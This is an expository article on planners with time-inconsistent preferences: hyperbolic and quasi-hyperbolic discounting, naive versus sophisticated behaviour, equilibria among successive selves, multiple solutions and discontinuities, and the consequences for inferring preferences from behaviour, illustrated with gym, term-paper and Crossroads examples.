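# Several solutions and hard computation in models of planners who foresee their own inconsistency

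## Inconsistent preferences, foresight and inference from behaviour

A person has time-inconsistent preferences if they rank one plan best today but another best when the later choice arrives, even though nothing unexpected has happened in between. The usual example is a smoker who means to quit after the weekend, and on Monday means to quit after the next one. Economists call a planner sophisticated if it foresees such changes of mind and so can plan around them. They model its behaviour as a game among its successive selves, where each self is the planner at one date and controls only that date's action.

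### Rewards, policies and discounting

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of states (the situations the planner can be in), actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function, which assigns a utility to what happens at each step. A policy specifies what the planner does in every situation it could reach, including those it never does reach, and may give probabilities for actions instead of a single action.

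A planner compares rewards that arrive at different times using a discount function, which gives the weight of a reward at each delay. Exponential discounting gives a reward at delay t the weight δᵗ, where δ is a fixed number below 1. Hyperbolic discounting gives it the weight 1/(1+kt), which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is a simplified version with weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. Here δ is the long-run discount factor, and β, also below 1, is the present bias, which reduces the weight of all future rewards by the same proportion. Laibson's 1997 paper *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* took this form from Phelps and Pollak's 1968 model of altruism between generations because it keeps the shape of the hyperbola and most of the algebraic convenience of the exponential. With Laibson's illustrative values, β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, the weights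 are 1, 0.594, 0.588 and 0.582. Delaying an immediate reward by one period reduces its value by 41 percent, and each further period lowers the remaining value by 1 percent.

Hyperbolic discounting produces preference reversals. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) note in *Time Consistent Discounting* that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet thirty days later would take $100 at once over $110 the next day. Weighting each sum by 1/(1+t), with t in days, reproduces this pattern. At first, the $110 is worth 110/32 = 3.44 and the $100 is worth 100/31 = 3.23, so the larger sum is preferred. Thirty days later they are worth 55 and 100, so the smaller sum is preferred.

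Whether a planner's ranking of two rewards survives as they approach depends on the ratio between the weights of their dates. Under exponential discounting, one day's extra delay always multiplies the weight by δ, so the ranking survives. Under the hyperbola, the same day multiplies the weight by 31/32 from a month off and by 1/2 from close up. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that exponential discounting is the only consistent kind when weights depend on delay alone. That condition is essential, because weights that depend on the calendar date do not cause inconsistency. In Strotz's example, a glass of champagne on 26 September may count for more because it is one's birthday, rather than because the day is near. Lattimore and Hutter generalised the result to planners whose discounting changes with age. Such planners are consistent exactly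 when the weights they use at any date are proportional, over the time still to come, to the weights they used at the start. A planner that counts every reward up to a fixed calendar date equally, and nothing afterwards, is therefore consistent.

### The gym example

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives a small example. A planner can buy a gym membership or go home. If it buys the membership, it can then exercise or go home. If it exercises, it receives the benefit one step later. The rewards are −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefit and 0 for going home, and a reward t steps away is weighted by 1/(1+t).

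| Plan | Value before buying | Value after buying |
|---|---|---|
| Go home at once | 0 | no longer available |
| Buy, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| Buy, exercise, enjoy | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 |

Before buying, the full programme is the best of the three plans. After buying, going home is better, because the effort is now immediate and counts in full while the benefit is still a step away.

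What the planner does depends on how it treats this reversal. A resolute planner sticks to its initial ranking, so it buys and exercises. A naive planner makes a new best plan at every state and wrongly expects to follow it. It buys, intending to exercise, and then goes home, which is the worst of the three outcomes by its original ranking. A sophisticated planner predicts that it would go home after buying. Buying would therefore lead to −1 and staying away leads to 0, so it never buys.

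These differences vanish under exponential discounting, as Skalse and Abate prove in general. In the gym example, exercising after the purchase is worth −16 + 30δ, which is positive once δ exceeds 0.53. The whole programme is worth buying only once δ exceeds about 0.59, so any exponential planner who buys it will also exercise. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting with δ = 1, the programme is worth −1 + 14β before the purchase, and exercising is worth −16 + 30β afterwards. For every β between 1/14 and 8/15, the planner therefore prefers beforehand to buy the programme and exercise, but prefers not to exercise after buying it.

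A naive planner, which wrongly expects to stick to its plan, can end up with nothing. Lattimore and Hutter describe one that counts only rewards at the current step and the next. At each step it can take a prize or wait, and the prize rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. Because the next prize is always larger, the planner waits, intending to take the prize at the next step. When that step comes, it reasons the same way again, so it waits forever.

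### Planning around one's later selves

Strotz described two responses open to someone who foresees the problem. The first is precommitment, which means removing the later option or attaching a penalty to it. The sophisticated planner at the gym would give up as much as 1 at the start for a device that forced it to exercise. Strotz's examples of such devices were Christmas savings clubs with poor returns and his own choice to have nine months' salary spread over twelve, although he could have used the interest. He thought that uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities kept people from binding themselves more often. The second response, consistent planning, is to look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". Strotz used the term "spendthrift" for someone who doesn't see the problem and keeps remaking plans.

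In 1968, Pollak distinguished naive planners from sophisticated ones, and he and later writers modelled consistent planning as a game. In Laibson's 1997 model, a consumer has one self per period, and each self chooses only that period's spending and saving. A solution is, roughly, a complete policy from which no self would gain by departing alone. Laibson used the model to argue that hard-to-sell assets, such as pensions and houses, serve as commitment devices, and that financial innovation can leave people worse off by making their wealth too easy to spend.

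Rabin and O'Donoghue (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, studied a person who must do a task exactly once. They found that sophistication, or foresight of one's own inconsistency, reduces procrastination over unpleasant tasks but makes people rush into pleasant ones. Sarver (2024) goes through their examples in the lecture notes *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*. In one, a student has four periods in which to write a term paper, and the effort it takes rises from 3 to 5, 8 and 13 as the deadline nears. The reward is the same whenever the student writes the paper. β is 1/2 and δ is 1, so future effort counts half as much as present effort.

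- A student with no present bias writes the paper at once, for 3.
- The naive student compares 3 now with half of 5 next period, and waits. The same comparison comes out the same way in the next two periods, and the paper costs 13.
- The sophisticated student reasons back from the deadline. In the third period they would put the work off, since 8 now is worse than half of 13. In the second period they would know this, and would write the paper for 5 to avoid the 13. In the first period, then, waiting leads to an effort of 5, which counts as 2.5 against 3 now. They wait one period and then write.

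If the task is instead to choose one of four weekends to see a film, and the films give pleasures of 3, 5, 8 and 13 in that order, the unbiased person waits for the last and best film and the naive person goes to the third. The sophisticated person goes to the first, which is the worst, because each self expects the next one to go rather than wait.

Behaviour based on such a chain of predictions can depend on remote details. Suppose the effort of writing grows by half each period. The sophisticated student then finishes in the second period if the total number of periods is even and in the first if it is odd, so adding one period at the end, however distant, changes what they do today. Sarver finds this pattern a bit strange and possibly unrealistic, and suggests that the solution concept may be partly responsible.

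### From behaviour back to utilities

The models so far take utilities as given and derive behaviour from them. Many researchers do the reverse and infer utilities from behaviour. Economists do this in the field of dynamic discrete choice, to predict what people would do under conditions that have never held, such as a much lower car tax in Denmark. Computer scientists do it in inverse reinforcement learning, so that a machine can pursue what a person wants. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields have come to use much the same mathematics.

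The analyst begins with a behavioural model that takes utilities and discount parameters and returns a probability for each action in each state. The model uses probabilities because people in the same observed situation do different things. Under the common softmax rule, more valuable actions are more probable, and a noise precision, α, sets how strongly value affects probability. The likelihood of some observed behaviour is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each observed choice. If it gives 0.6 to buying the membership and 0.7 to going home afterwards, the likelihood of the pair is 0.42. The analyst then works backwards from the behaviour, either finding the utilities that maximise the likelihood or combining the likelihood with prior probabilities to get a probability for each candidate set of utilities.

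The gym example shows how much the preferences inferred by inverting the model depend on the kind of planner assumed. Suppose the benefit of exercise is an unknown number B, the other rewards and the weights 1/(1+t) stay the same, and there is no noise. The programme looks worth buying when B exceeds 27, but after the purchase, exercising looks worthwhile only when B exceeds 32.

| Observed behaviour | If resolute | If naive | If sophisticated |
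|---|---|---|---|
| Goes home at once | B below 27 | B below 27 | B below 32 |
| Buys, then goes home | impossible | B between 27 and 32 | impossible |
| Buys and exercises | B above 27 | B above 32 | B above 32 |

A sophisticated planner that skips exercise may value it much more than a naive planner that also skips it. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) highlights such cases, in which the two types make the same poor choice for different reasons.

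Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, carried out this kind of inference on a simulated town. Alice sets off for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and stops there. Beth, with similar tastes, takes a longer route that avoids the shop. An analyst who assumes consistent planning must attribute both walks to noise or odd tastes. An analyst who allows for hyperbolic discounting can explain both by a preference for the cafe, with Alice as a naive planner and Beth as a sophisticated one. In another test, the simulated person ate at the donut shop on two occasions out of three, yet the inferred probability that they preferred the cafe was 0.59. Under a model without time inconsistency, the inferred preference was for donuts. The researchers also showed 120 people walks like Alice's and Beth's, after earlier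 episodes suggesting a liking for the cafe, and these people rated giving in to temptation and avoiding it as the best explanations.

Rawat and Rust lay out the convenient properties of the map from utilities to behaviour for a planner with exponential discounting. The value of each state equals the value of the best action there, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Applying this equation repeatedly to any initial guess multiplies the error by at most the discount factor each time, so the equation has exactly one solution and iteration always converges to it. With softmax choice, the solution also varies smoothly with the utilities, and standard statistical theory applies to the likelihood. Inferring utilities from behaviour still has difficulties. Many reward functions generate the same behaviour, and without further assumptions an analyst can fit any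 pattern of choices perfectly by using the logarithm of each choice probability as the reward. The most direct method also solves the whole planning problem again for every trial value of the utilities, and in the standard fast algorithm the work per step grows with the cube of the number of states.

A sophisticated planner can have more than one solution, and a small change in utility can abruptly change its choice. In the gym example, when B is exactly 32, a planner that has bought is indifferent between exercising and going home. If it would exercise, buying is worth 1.67 at the start, so it buys. If it would go home, buying is worth −1, so it stays away. Both policies are solutions. Only staying away is a solution when B is slightly below 32, and only buying and exercising is a solution when B is slightly above it. A tiny increase in B can therefore switch the planner's first choice and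 raise its value at the start from 0 to 1.67.

The same trouble is worse in larger problems. Skalse and Abate prove that a hyperbolic planner can have several sophisticated policies with different values even when the problem is sure to end. Laibson found that the best responses of selves a few periods from the end can be discontinuous, and had to restrict the path of labour income to rule this out. Krusell and Smith added quasi-hyperbolic discounting to a standard growth model and found a continuum of solutions, which, as *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes, complicates both theory and computation. An analyst who wants to predict a sophisticated planner's behaviour, or infer its utilities from that behaviour, therefore needs to know how probable the behaviour is and what it reveals when the same utilities allow several solutions, when behaviour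 changes discontinuously with utilities, or when a solution takes too much computation to find.

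## The game among successive selves

In the game among selves, the self at date t knows the history, which is the record of all earlier states and actions, and chooses a single action. Its payoff comes from the rewards that arrive from date t onwards, weighted as the planner weights them at date t. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting the payoff is

uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + ...),

where uₜ is the utility at date t. The next self gives uₜ₊₁ its full weight and applies β only to what comes after. The two therefore disagree about how much utility to give up at date t+1 for the sake of later dates, and it is the next self that decides. Besides Pollak, the early advocates of treating this conflict as a game included Peleg and Yaari, and Goldman, according to *Investment and Consumption without Commitment* (2007).

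Lattimore and Hutter let each self have its own list of weights, and give an example with two decisions. The first self weights rewards at dates 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2. The second self weights rewards at dates 2 and 3 by 3 and 1. The first self can take a reward of 4 immediately and nothing afterwards, or let the second self choose between two other sequences.

| Rewards at dates 1, 2, 3 | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
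|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | not on offer |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The first self likes the last sequence best, but the second self would choose the middle one. The first self therefore takes the 4.

### The one-action test

A solution is a complete policy that passes the following test at every date and after every history. Keep the rest of the policy fixed, including what it prescribes for later selves, and change only the action at that point. The self who acts there must not gain. If Vₜ(π | h) is the value to self t of following policy π after history h, the condition is

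Vₜ(π | h) ≥ Vₜ(π′ | h)

for every π′ that differs from π only at date t. Game theorists call such a policy a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a subgame being whatever remains of the game after some history. In *Here, there and everywhere* (2026), likewise, each self together with a past trajectory defines a subgame of its own.

The test has to cover histories that the policy never produces. Suppose that the benefit of exercise in the gym example is 40, with the hyperbolic weights 1/(1+t). Consider the policy "stay at home, and if you ever do buy a membership, go home then too". The policy passes the test for the first self, since buying would lose 1. But a self that had bought would get −16 + 40/2 = 4 from exercising and 0 from going home, so the policy fails the test for that self. The first self stays at home only because it wrongly predicts that the second would go home after buying. The true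 solution is to buy and exercise.

The test changes one action at a time because each self controls only one action. With a benefit of 30, the planner at the start would gain 1 if it could change two actions together, buying and then exercising. But a later self controls the second action, so the policy of staying at home passes the test.

*Variance strikes back* (2025) notes that researchers widely agree on this definition when time runs in discrete steps. In continuous time, a self that controlled a single instant would not affect its own payoff, so every policy would satisfy the definition. Ekeland and Lazrak instead let the self at time t act together with its successors over a short interval, then shrink the interval to zero.

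### Two equations in place of one

Krusell and Smith (1999), in *Consumption-Savings Decisions with Quasi-Geometric Discounting*, write out what a solution requires in a simple saving problem. A consumer starts each period with capital k, which yields f(k), and divides this between consumption and next period's capital k′. Suppose the consumer predicts that all later selves will save by a rule g, which turns capital k into capital g(k). The current self chooses k′ to maximise

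u(f(k) − k′) + βδV(k′),

where V is the value it attaches to the capital it hands on. That value must satisfy

V(k) = u(f(k) − g(k)) + δV(g(k)).

The rule g is a solution if g(k) is also the current self's best choice at every k.

The second equation contains δ without β because V reflects the preferences of today's self, who gives tomorrow's utility a weight of βδ and the following day's a weight of βδ². The first equation already applies the common factor βδ, which leaves weights of 1, δ, δ² and so on for V. Tomorrow's self, who makes tomorrow's choice, gives the same two days weights of 1 and βδ. V therefore applies today's more patient weights to choices made by a less patient self, and in general those choices do not maximise it.

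A little algebra shows how far apart the two are. Let W be the value of the policy to the self who is acting, u(f(k) − g(k)) + βδV(g(k)). Multiplying the equation for V by β and subtracting it from W gives

W = βV + (1 − β)u.

Each self therefore maximises a mixture of what its predecessor would want it to maximise and its own immediate utility. In the gym example with a benefit of 30, β = 1/2 and δ = 1, exercising after the purchase has V = −16 + 30 = 14 but W = −16 + 15 = −1. For going home, V and W are both 0. The later self goes home, so the first self must use V = 0 when it evaluates buying, which is then worth −1. If the later self could be relied on to exercise, buying would be worth 6.

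With β = 1 the mixture reduces to V. The acting self then maximises the same quantity that its predecessor uses to value its behaviour, and the two equations merge into one:

V(k) = max over k′ of [u(f(k) − k′) + δV(k′)].

This is the exponential planner's Bellman equation, whose single solution the previous section described. Two actions may still tie, but if they tie for the acting self, they now tie for its earlier selves too, so no self's payoff depends on which one the planner picks. With β below 1, two actions that tie on W differ on V unless they give the same immediate utility. Lattimore and Hutter prove more generally that if discounting is consistent, every solution of the game has the same value to each self.

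Quasi-hyperbolic planners need only two value functions because the weights on successive future dates always have the ratio δ. *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues, 2023) defines the corresponding pair for any discount function d. The acting self weights coming rewards by d(0), d(1), d(2), ..., while its predecessor weights the same rewards by d(1), d(2), d(3), .... Under hyperbolic discounting, each further step of delay changes the proportions between the weights, so no single recursive equation links V in one state to V in the next. Skalse and Abate therefore define a separate value function for each starting delay. Planners can also be inconsistent because their objective depends on their current state or is nonlinear. For such planners, *Existence of Markov equilibrium control in discrete time* (2023) uses an "extended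 Bellman equation" that Björk and Murgoci derived.

Lattimore and Hutter alter their two-decision example to show that a solution need not maximise any fixed weighted sum of rewards, even one whose weights belong to no actual self. They lower the 3 in the sequence (1, 3, 0) to 1. The second self now values that sequence at 3 and prefers (1, 1, 3), which it values at 6. Knowing this, the first self gives up the immediate 4 and passes the decision on. A planner who maximised one fixed weighted sum, and who strictly preferred to take the 4 before, would have no reason to switch, since the only change is that a sequence it had rejected has become worse. To ensure that the same weights apply to both versions of the example, they combine the two into one problem and let chance decide which version the planner meets.

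A solution can also call for an action that no self would choose if all the others shared its preferences. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) studies planners whose selves each discount exponentially, but with a factor that changes with the date. In one example, the first self has a factor of 0.1 and all later selves have 0.8. A planner with 0.1 throughout would stay in the starting state, and one with 0.8 throughout would move to a second state. The actual first self instead goes to a third state, for a reward of 4 now and 3 at every later step, because it knows that if it stayed, the next self would make a move that brings no immediate reward.

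### Solving from the end

If a problem is sure to finish within a fixed number of steps, backward induction finds a solution and so also proves that one exists. Skalse and Abate describe the procedure for finitely many states and actions. It sorts the states into layers by the length of the longest path that can start from each.

1. In a layer-1 state every action ends the problem. The self there picks an action with the highest immediate reward.
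2. Suppose that every state in layers 1 to n already has an action. From a state in layer n+1, every action leads to a lower layer, where behaviour is settled, so each action has a definite value to the self who must choose. There are finitely many actions, so at least one is best, and the self picks it.
3. The new choice leaves the earlier ones intact, since no path leads from a lower layer back up. Repeating step 2 up to the top layer gives every state an action that its self cannot improve on, which is what the one-action test requires.

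The argument works for any discount function. It also shows that the planner doesn't need to randomise, because a best action is available at every step.

The policy depends only on the state here because the planner can never return to a state it has left. In many problems with a deadline, though, the planner faces the same situation in several periods, as the student does with the unwritten term paper. The proof still works if the date counts as part of the state, but then behaviour may vary with the date, as when the student waits in the first period and writes in the second.

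It matters that each self has finitely many actions, because a self with infinitely many may have no best one. Someone who can save any amount, for example, may face a later self whose spending jumps once savings reach some threshold. The current self's payoff may then keep rising as savings approach the threshold and drop when they reach it, so that no amount is best.

### Problems without a last date

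Backward induction has no last step to start from if the problem can go on forever. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a deterministic solution still exists if there are finitely many actions and observations, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the expected value of everything after date t shrinks to zero as t grows, whatever policy the selves follow. The last condition always holds when a self's weights have a finite sum. Hyperbolic weights have no finite sum, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, so a hyperbolic planner meets the condition only in environments where expected rewards dwindle over time.

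The proof truncates the problem at later and later dates. For each n = 1, 2, …, let πₙ be a solution, found by backward induction, of the version in which rewards stop after date n. There are only finitely many ways to act at the first date, so infinitely many of these policies agree there. Among those, infinitely many also agree on what to do at the second date after each possible history, and so on for later dates. These shared choices define a policy π for the endless problem. For any date, some truncated solution with a later cut-off matches π up to that date.

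Suppose that some self could gain ε by changing one action of π. There is a date after which everything is worth less than ε/4 to that self, and a truncated solution that matches π until that date. Switching from π in the endless problem to this solution in the truncated one alters the self's payoff by less than ε/4, whether or not the self changes its action. The self would therefore still gain more than ε/2 by changing its action in the truncated problem, which is impossible because the policy is a solution there.

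This argument doesn't give a procedure for finding π, because it has no rule for choosing which truncated solutions to keep. It also doesn't show that π is unique, and different choices can lead to different limits. Gan and colleagues give a constructive proof for their planners with changing discount factors, but it also assumes that the discount factor converges to a limit at which the optimal policy is unique, apart from policies that are equally good at every discount factor. This assumption excludes only finitely many limiting discount factors, because the difference between two policies' values is a ratio of polynomials in the discount factor, which has finitely many zeros unless the policies are equivalent. Under this assumption, all selves from some date on agree on the best policy, so backward induction can start from that date.

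### What an action may depend on

The general definition allows an action to depend on the whole history, so a planner can respond to its own past conduct. Suppose someone can exercise every day, losing 16 units of utility today and gaining 30 tomorrow, with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. One session on its own is worth −16 + 0.45 × 30 = −2.5, so never exercising is a solution. Another solution is to exercise as long as one has never skipped a day, and never again after the first lapse. A self that has never skipped can skip today, which is worth 0, or exercise, which is worth −2.5 for today's session plus 49.5 for all the sessions that follow, so it exercises. After a lapse, today's choice no longer affects later conduct, so a session is worth only −2.5 and skipping is best.

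A date-dependent solution uses only the state and the date. In a Markov decision process, Lattimore and Hutter's construction can always produce one, because backward induction can break ties by state and date alone, and the limit keeps this property.

In a stationary solution, actions depend only on the state. Krusell and Smith impose this on their consumer, whose saving may depend on current wealth but not on the date or on how the wealth came about. Stationarity is convenient for studying behaviour because observations from different dates then reflect the same rule. It doesn't weaken the one-action test, since the current self can still try any action and has no reason to consider anything but the state if all later selves consider only that. However, Cao and Wang (2026) point out in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* that a stationary solution without randomisation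 may not exist when a problem has no fixed end, even with finitely many states.

Randomised solutions fill this gap. A self may mix only actions that are equally good for it. Earlier selves usually care which of these it takes, so its probabilities affect what they want to do and can be adjusted until each self's choice is best given the others'. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that a randomised stationary solution exists for finitely many states and a broad class of discount functions, provided that total discounted rewards stay finite and some smoothness assumptions hold. They first add a bonus for randomness, of size λ, to the planner's payoff. The best response to any predicted future is then a softmax rule with noise precision 1/λ, which changes continuously with the prediction. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some prediction therefore matches the behaviour it leads to. They then let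 λ shrink to zero and show that the softmax solutions approach a solution of the original problem. Cao and Wang extend the method to infinitely many states and unbounded rewards. An exponential planner gains nothing from randomising, since some deterministic policy always does as well.

An approximate solution is sometimes easier to obtain. In an ε-solution, no self can gain more than ε by changing its action. Gan and colleagues show that, with changing discount factors, such a solution exists even without their assumption about the limit. Cao and Wang obtain ε-solutions from softmax policies when discounting is strong enough. Their bound on ε combines the distortion from the randomness bonus with the error from stopping the computation early.

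A small ε limits how much each self loses by its own choice, but it doesn't guarantee that behaviour is close to an exact solution. In the original gym example with hyperbolic weights and a benefit of 31.9, exercise is worth −0.05 after buying, so "buy and exercise" is an ε-solution with ε = 0.05. It gives the first self about 1.63. The only exact solution is to stay at home, which gives the first self 0.

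### Whether later selves are separate players

Philosophers have questioned the picture of a person as a series of players. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), the underlying difficulty is that a series of choices can serve someone's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well. Foresight doesn't always help. For example, someone may want to watch one episode of a television series and, at the start, prefer none to two, but know that after the first they will want a second. A sophisticated viewer foresees that one episode will lead to two and so watches none, although at every moment they would rather watch one than none.

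Gold (2013), in *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control*, criticizes decision theory for treating weakness of will as a conflict between "transient agents". On that view, the present self can exercise self-control only by changing later selves' incentives or options. Yet people seem able simply to make a resolution and keep it. The viewer could decide on one episode and then switch off the television. Defenders of resolute choice, such as the philosopher Edward McClennen, think it can be rational to carry out a plan because one adopted it, even if one would otherwise now prefer something else.

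A defender of the model can reply that it does not depend on any view of personal identity. It assumes that rankings change over time and that an earlier decision does not by itself determine a later action, and both can be true of one continuing person. The model can also include resolutions. If breaking one is unpleasant, the payoffs should reflect that. In the daily exercise example, the rule "exercise as long as you have never skipped" works much like a resolution even without an added penalty, because after one lapse the person would stop exercising.

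This answers the objection that the model has no place for resolutions, but it doesn't settle what a person ought to do. Someone might hold that the viewer should switch off after one episode even if nothing bad would follow from watching another. Lattimore and Hutter say it isn't always philosophically clear that people should follow a solution of the game. Predicting behaviour depends on whether people keep resolutions without further incentives. Those who do are better described as resolute planners than as sophisticated ones.

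Behaviour alone may not show which description is right. In the original gym example, suppose that going home after buying the membership breaks a resolution, which lowers the planner's payoff by r. A sophisticated planner that has bought will exercise if −16 + B/2 > −r, that is, if B > 32 − 2r, where B is the benefit of exercise. Buying is worthwhile if B also exceeds 27. If r is 1, the benefit needed for the planner to buy and then exercise falls from 32 to 30. Once r reaches 2.5, the planner makes the same observable choices as a resolute one at every level of benefit. An analyst who sees someone buy a membership and use it can't tell whether they value exercise highly or find it hard to break a resolution.

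## Ties and jumps in problems with a fixed end

If two actions tie for the self who must choose, as they do in the gym example when the benefit of exercise is exactly 32, backward induction allows either one. A problem that is sure to end can therefore have several solutions. Skalse and Abate study the consequences of ties in a simpler problem called Crossroads.

### The Crossroads example

At the first step the planner can take a reward of 1/2 and stop, or it can enter, which gives no immediate reward. After entering, it can take a reward of 1 or wait one more step for a reward of 2. The weights are again 1/(1+t).

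| Action after entering | Value to the later self | Value to the earlier self |
|---|---|---|
| Take 1 at once | 1 | 1/2 |
| Wait for 2 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 |

The later self is indifferent between taking the 1 and waiting, but the earlier self would rather it waited. Let p be the probability that the later self takes the 1. To the earlier self, entering is worth p/2 + 2(1 − p)/3 = 2/3 − p/6, while stopping is worth 1/2. The earlier self must therefore enter if p is below 1, and may either enter or stop if p is exactly 1.

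Skalse and Abate compare two of the resulting solutions. In one, the planner enters and waits, which is worth 2/3 at the start. In the other, it takes the 1/2, but would take the 1 if it entered. Both pass the one-action test. Their average is a planner that chooses each action with probability 1/2 at both steps. Entering is then worth 7/12, which is more than 1/2, so the earlier self would gain by always entering. The average is therefore not a solution, which means the set of solutions is not convex. In a plot of the probability of entering against p, the solutions form two adjacent sides of a square and the average lies at its centre.

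This means that a table with a value for each action in each state can't always describe sophisticated behaviour. Exponential planners have such a table, and a policy is optimal exactly when it uses only actions with the highest value in their state. Naive planners have one too, and so do resolute planners if the table also lists the date. Sophisticated planners have no such table in Crossroads. Each of the four actions appears in some solution, so the table would have to give the two actions at each step the same value. But then it would also allow the average, which is not a solution. Even an analyst who knows the utilities exactly can't say what entering is worth without knowing how the later self will resolve its tie.

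### A small change in a later reward

Now suppose stopping at the first step gives a reward of 0.6 instead of 1/2, and the delayed reward is x instead of 2. The later self waits if x/2 is more than 1.

| x | Later self | Value of entering | Earlier self | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.90 | takes 1 | 0.50 | stays out | 0.60 |
| 1.99 | takes 1 | 0.50 | stays out | 0.60 |
| 2.01 | waits | 0.67 | enters | 0.67 |
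| 2.10 | waits | 0.70 | enters | 0.70 |

As x passes 2, the value of entering jumps from 0.5 to 0.667, and the earlier self switches from staying out to entering. It has a preference by a clear margin on both sides, favoring staying out by 0.1 just below 2 and entering by 0.067 just above. If it could commit itself to waiting, it would enter as soon as x exceeded 1.8, but until x reaches 2 it can't rely on its later self to wait.

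An exponential planner with δ = 1/2 also has its later tie at x = 2. Entering is worth 1/2 if the later self takes the 1 and x/4 if it waits. These are equal at x = 2, so the value of entering rises from there without a jump. The planner's first choice switches from staying out to entering at x = 2.4, but both options are worth 0.6 there, so the planner's value doesn't jump.

For a quasi-hyperbolic planner, the acting self's value W, the value V that its predecessor assigns to the same choice, and immediate utility u satisfy W = βV + (1 − β)u. If two actions tie on W and their immediate utilities differ by Δ, their values of V differ by Δ(1 − β)/β. The predecessor multiplies V by βδ, so its own value jumps by δ(1 − β)Δ when the later self switches from one action to the other. A single tie causes only a small jump when present bias is slight.

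A chain of decisions can make the jump much larger. Suppose a planner with β = 0.9 and δ = 1 will see exactly one of 50 weekly films, each 10 percent more enjoyable than the one before. If the film in week 49 is worth 1, waiting is worth 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, so the self in that week goes. As in the earlier example with four films, each self expects the next one to go, so the planner sees the first and worst film. If the last film is made 2 percent better, the self in week 49 compares 1 with 0.9 × 1.122 = 1.01 and waits. The self in week 48 then expects to see the last film, which is even better relative to its own, and also waits. Every earlier self does the same, and the planner sees a film more than a hundred times as enjoyable as the first one.

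Sarver shows that when the rewards in such chains are immediate, there are problems, however close β is to 1, in which a sophisticated planner's loss relative to an unbiased planner is almost as large as the limits on rewards and costs permit. When the costs are immediate instead, the largest possible loss shrinks to zero as β approaches 1.

### Whether ties are too rare to matter

One objection is that exact ties are rare. If x is drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability that it equals exactly 2 is zero. Megiddo (2023) notes in *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information* that backward induction gives a unique outcome when no player is indifferent between any two outcomes. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) treat a unique solution as the normal case in *Choice and Procrastination* when their problem has a deadline.

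The objection is right about the number of solutions, but the jump also affects predictions near the tie. If an analyst estimates x as 2, with an error of up to 0.01 either way, they can't tell whether the earlier self will enter or stay out, and reducing the error to 0.001 doesn't help. If the estimate were 2.5, the same error of 0.01 would leave the predicted behaviour unchanged and alter the value at the start by about 0.003. The practical importance of the jump therefore depends on how often the true parameters lie within the analyst's margin of error of a tie. Problems with many decisions have more places where this can happen. Noise in the later self's choices would turn the jump into a steep slope. For an analyst who infers x from behaviour, a large difference in behaviour near the tie may reflect only a small difference in x.

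Megiddo also explains why the usual remedy for ties, changing the numbers slightly, doesn't work here. In many areas of mathematics it doesn't matter how they are changed, but in a game it does, because other players' behaviour may depend on how the tie is broken. In Crossroads, raising x slightly and lowering it slightly both remove the tie but lead to different behaviour.

*Stability of Equilibria in Time-inconsistent Stopping Problems* (Bayraktar, Wang and Zhou, 2022) studies planners who decide when to stop and collect a reward. Two of its examples have the same numbers as Crossroads, and the best solution is worth 2/3 at the start. One example slightly raises the rewards for stopping early. The other instead adds a small chance that the process stays where it is for a step rather than moving on to the reward of 2. Either change, however small, reduces the value at the start to about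 1/2. The paper proves that, under fairly mild conditions, a slight change to a problem can make the value of the best solution jump down but not up. With exponential discounting, the value is continuous.

They restore a form of continuity by allowing ε-solutions as well as exact ones. In the Crossroads variant with x = 1.99, the later self loses only 0.005 by waiting. "Enter and wait" is therefore an ε-solution with ε = 0.005, and it is worth 0.663, close to the 0.667 at the tie. They recommend using ε-solutions to compute the best achievable value when rewards and probabilities are estimated. This removes the jump in the best value, but it does not determine behaviour near the tie. "Stay out, and take the 1 if you enter" is also an ε-solution for the same ε when x is 1.99 or 2.01, so both kinds of behaviour are allowed on both sides of the tie.

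Approximating a problem on a computer changes it slightly. *Binomial-tree approximation for time-inconsistent stopping* (2024) replaces a continuous-time stopping problem with one in discrete steps. It gives an example in which, if only exact solutions count, the computed value does not converge to the true value as the steps get finer.

### Conventions for breaking ties

A rule for what a self does when it is indifferent can prevent several solutions. Three such rules give different answers in the Crossroads variant at x = 2.

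| Convention | Later self | Value of entering | Earlier self, who can have 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the earlier self | waits | 0.667 | enters |
| Mix equally | takes 1 with probability 1/2 | 0.583 | stays out |
| Act now | takes 1 | 0.500 | stays out |

Skalse and Abate choose equal mixing, calling a stationary solution "canonical" if it gives equal probability to all actions that tie. They prove by backward induction that every problem with a fixed end has exactly one canonical solution. The resulting table of values is unique, but it doesn't describe all sophisticated behaviour. In the original Crossroads, entering is worth 7/12 under equal mixing, which excludes the solution in which the planner takes the 1/2. Equal mixing also depends on how the analyst lists the actions. If there were two equivalent ways to take the 1, the later self would take it with probability 2/3, and the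 value of entering would fall to 0.556.

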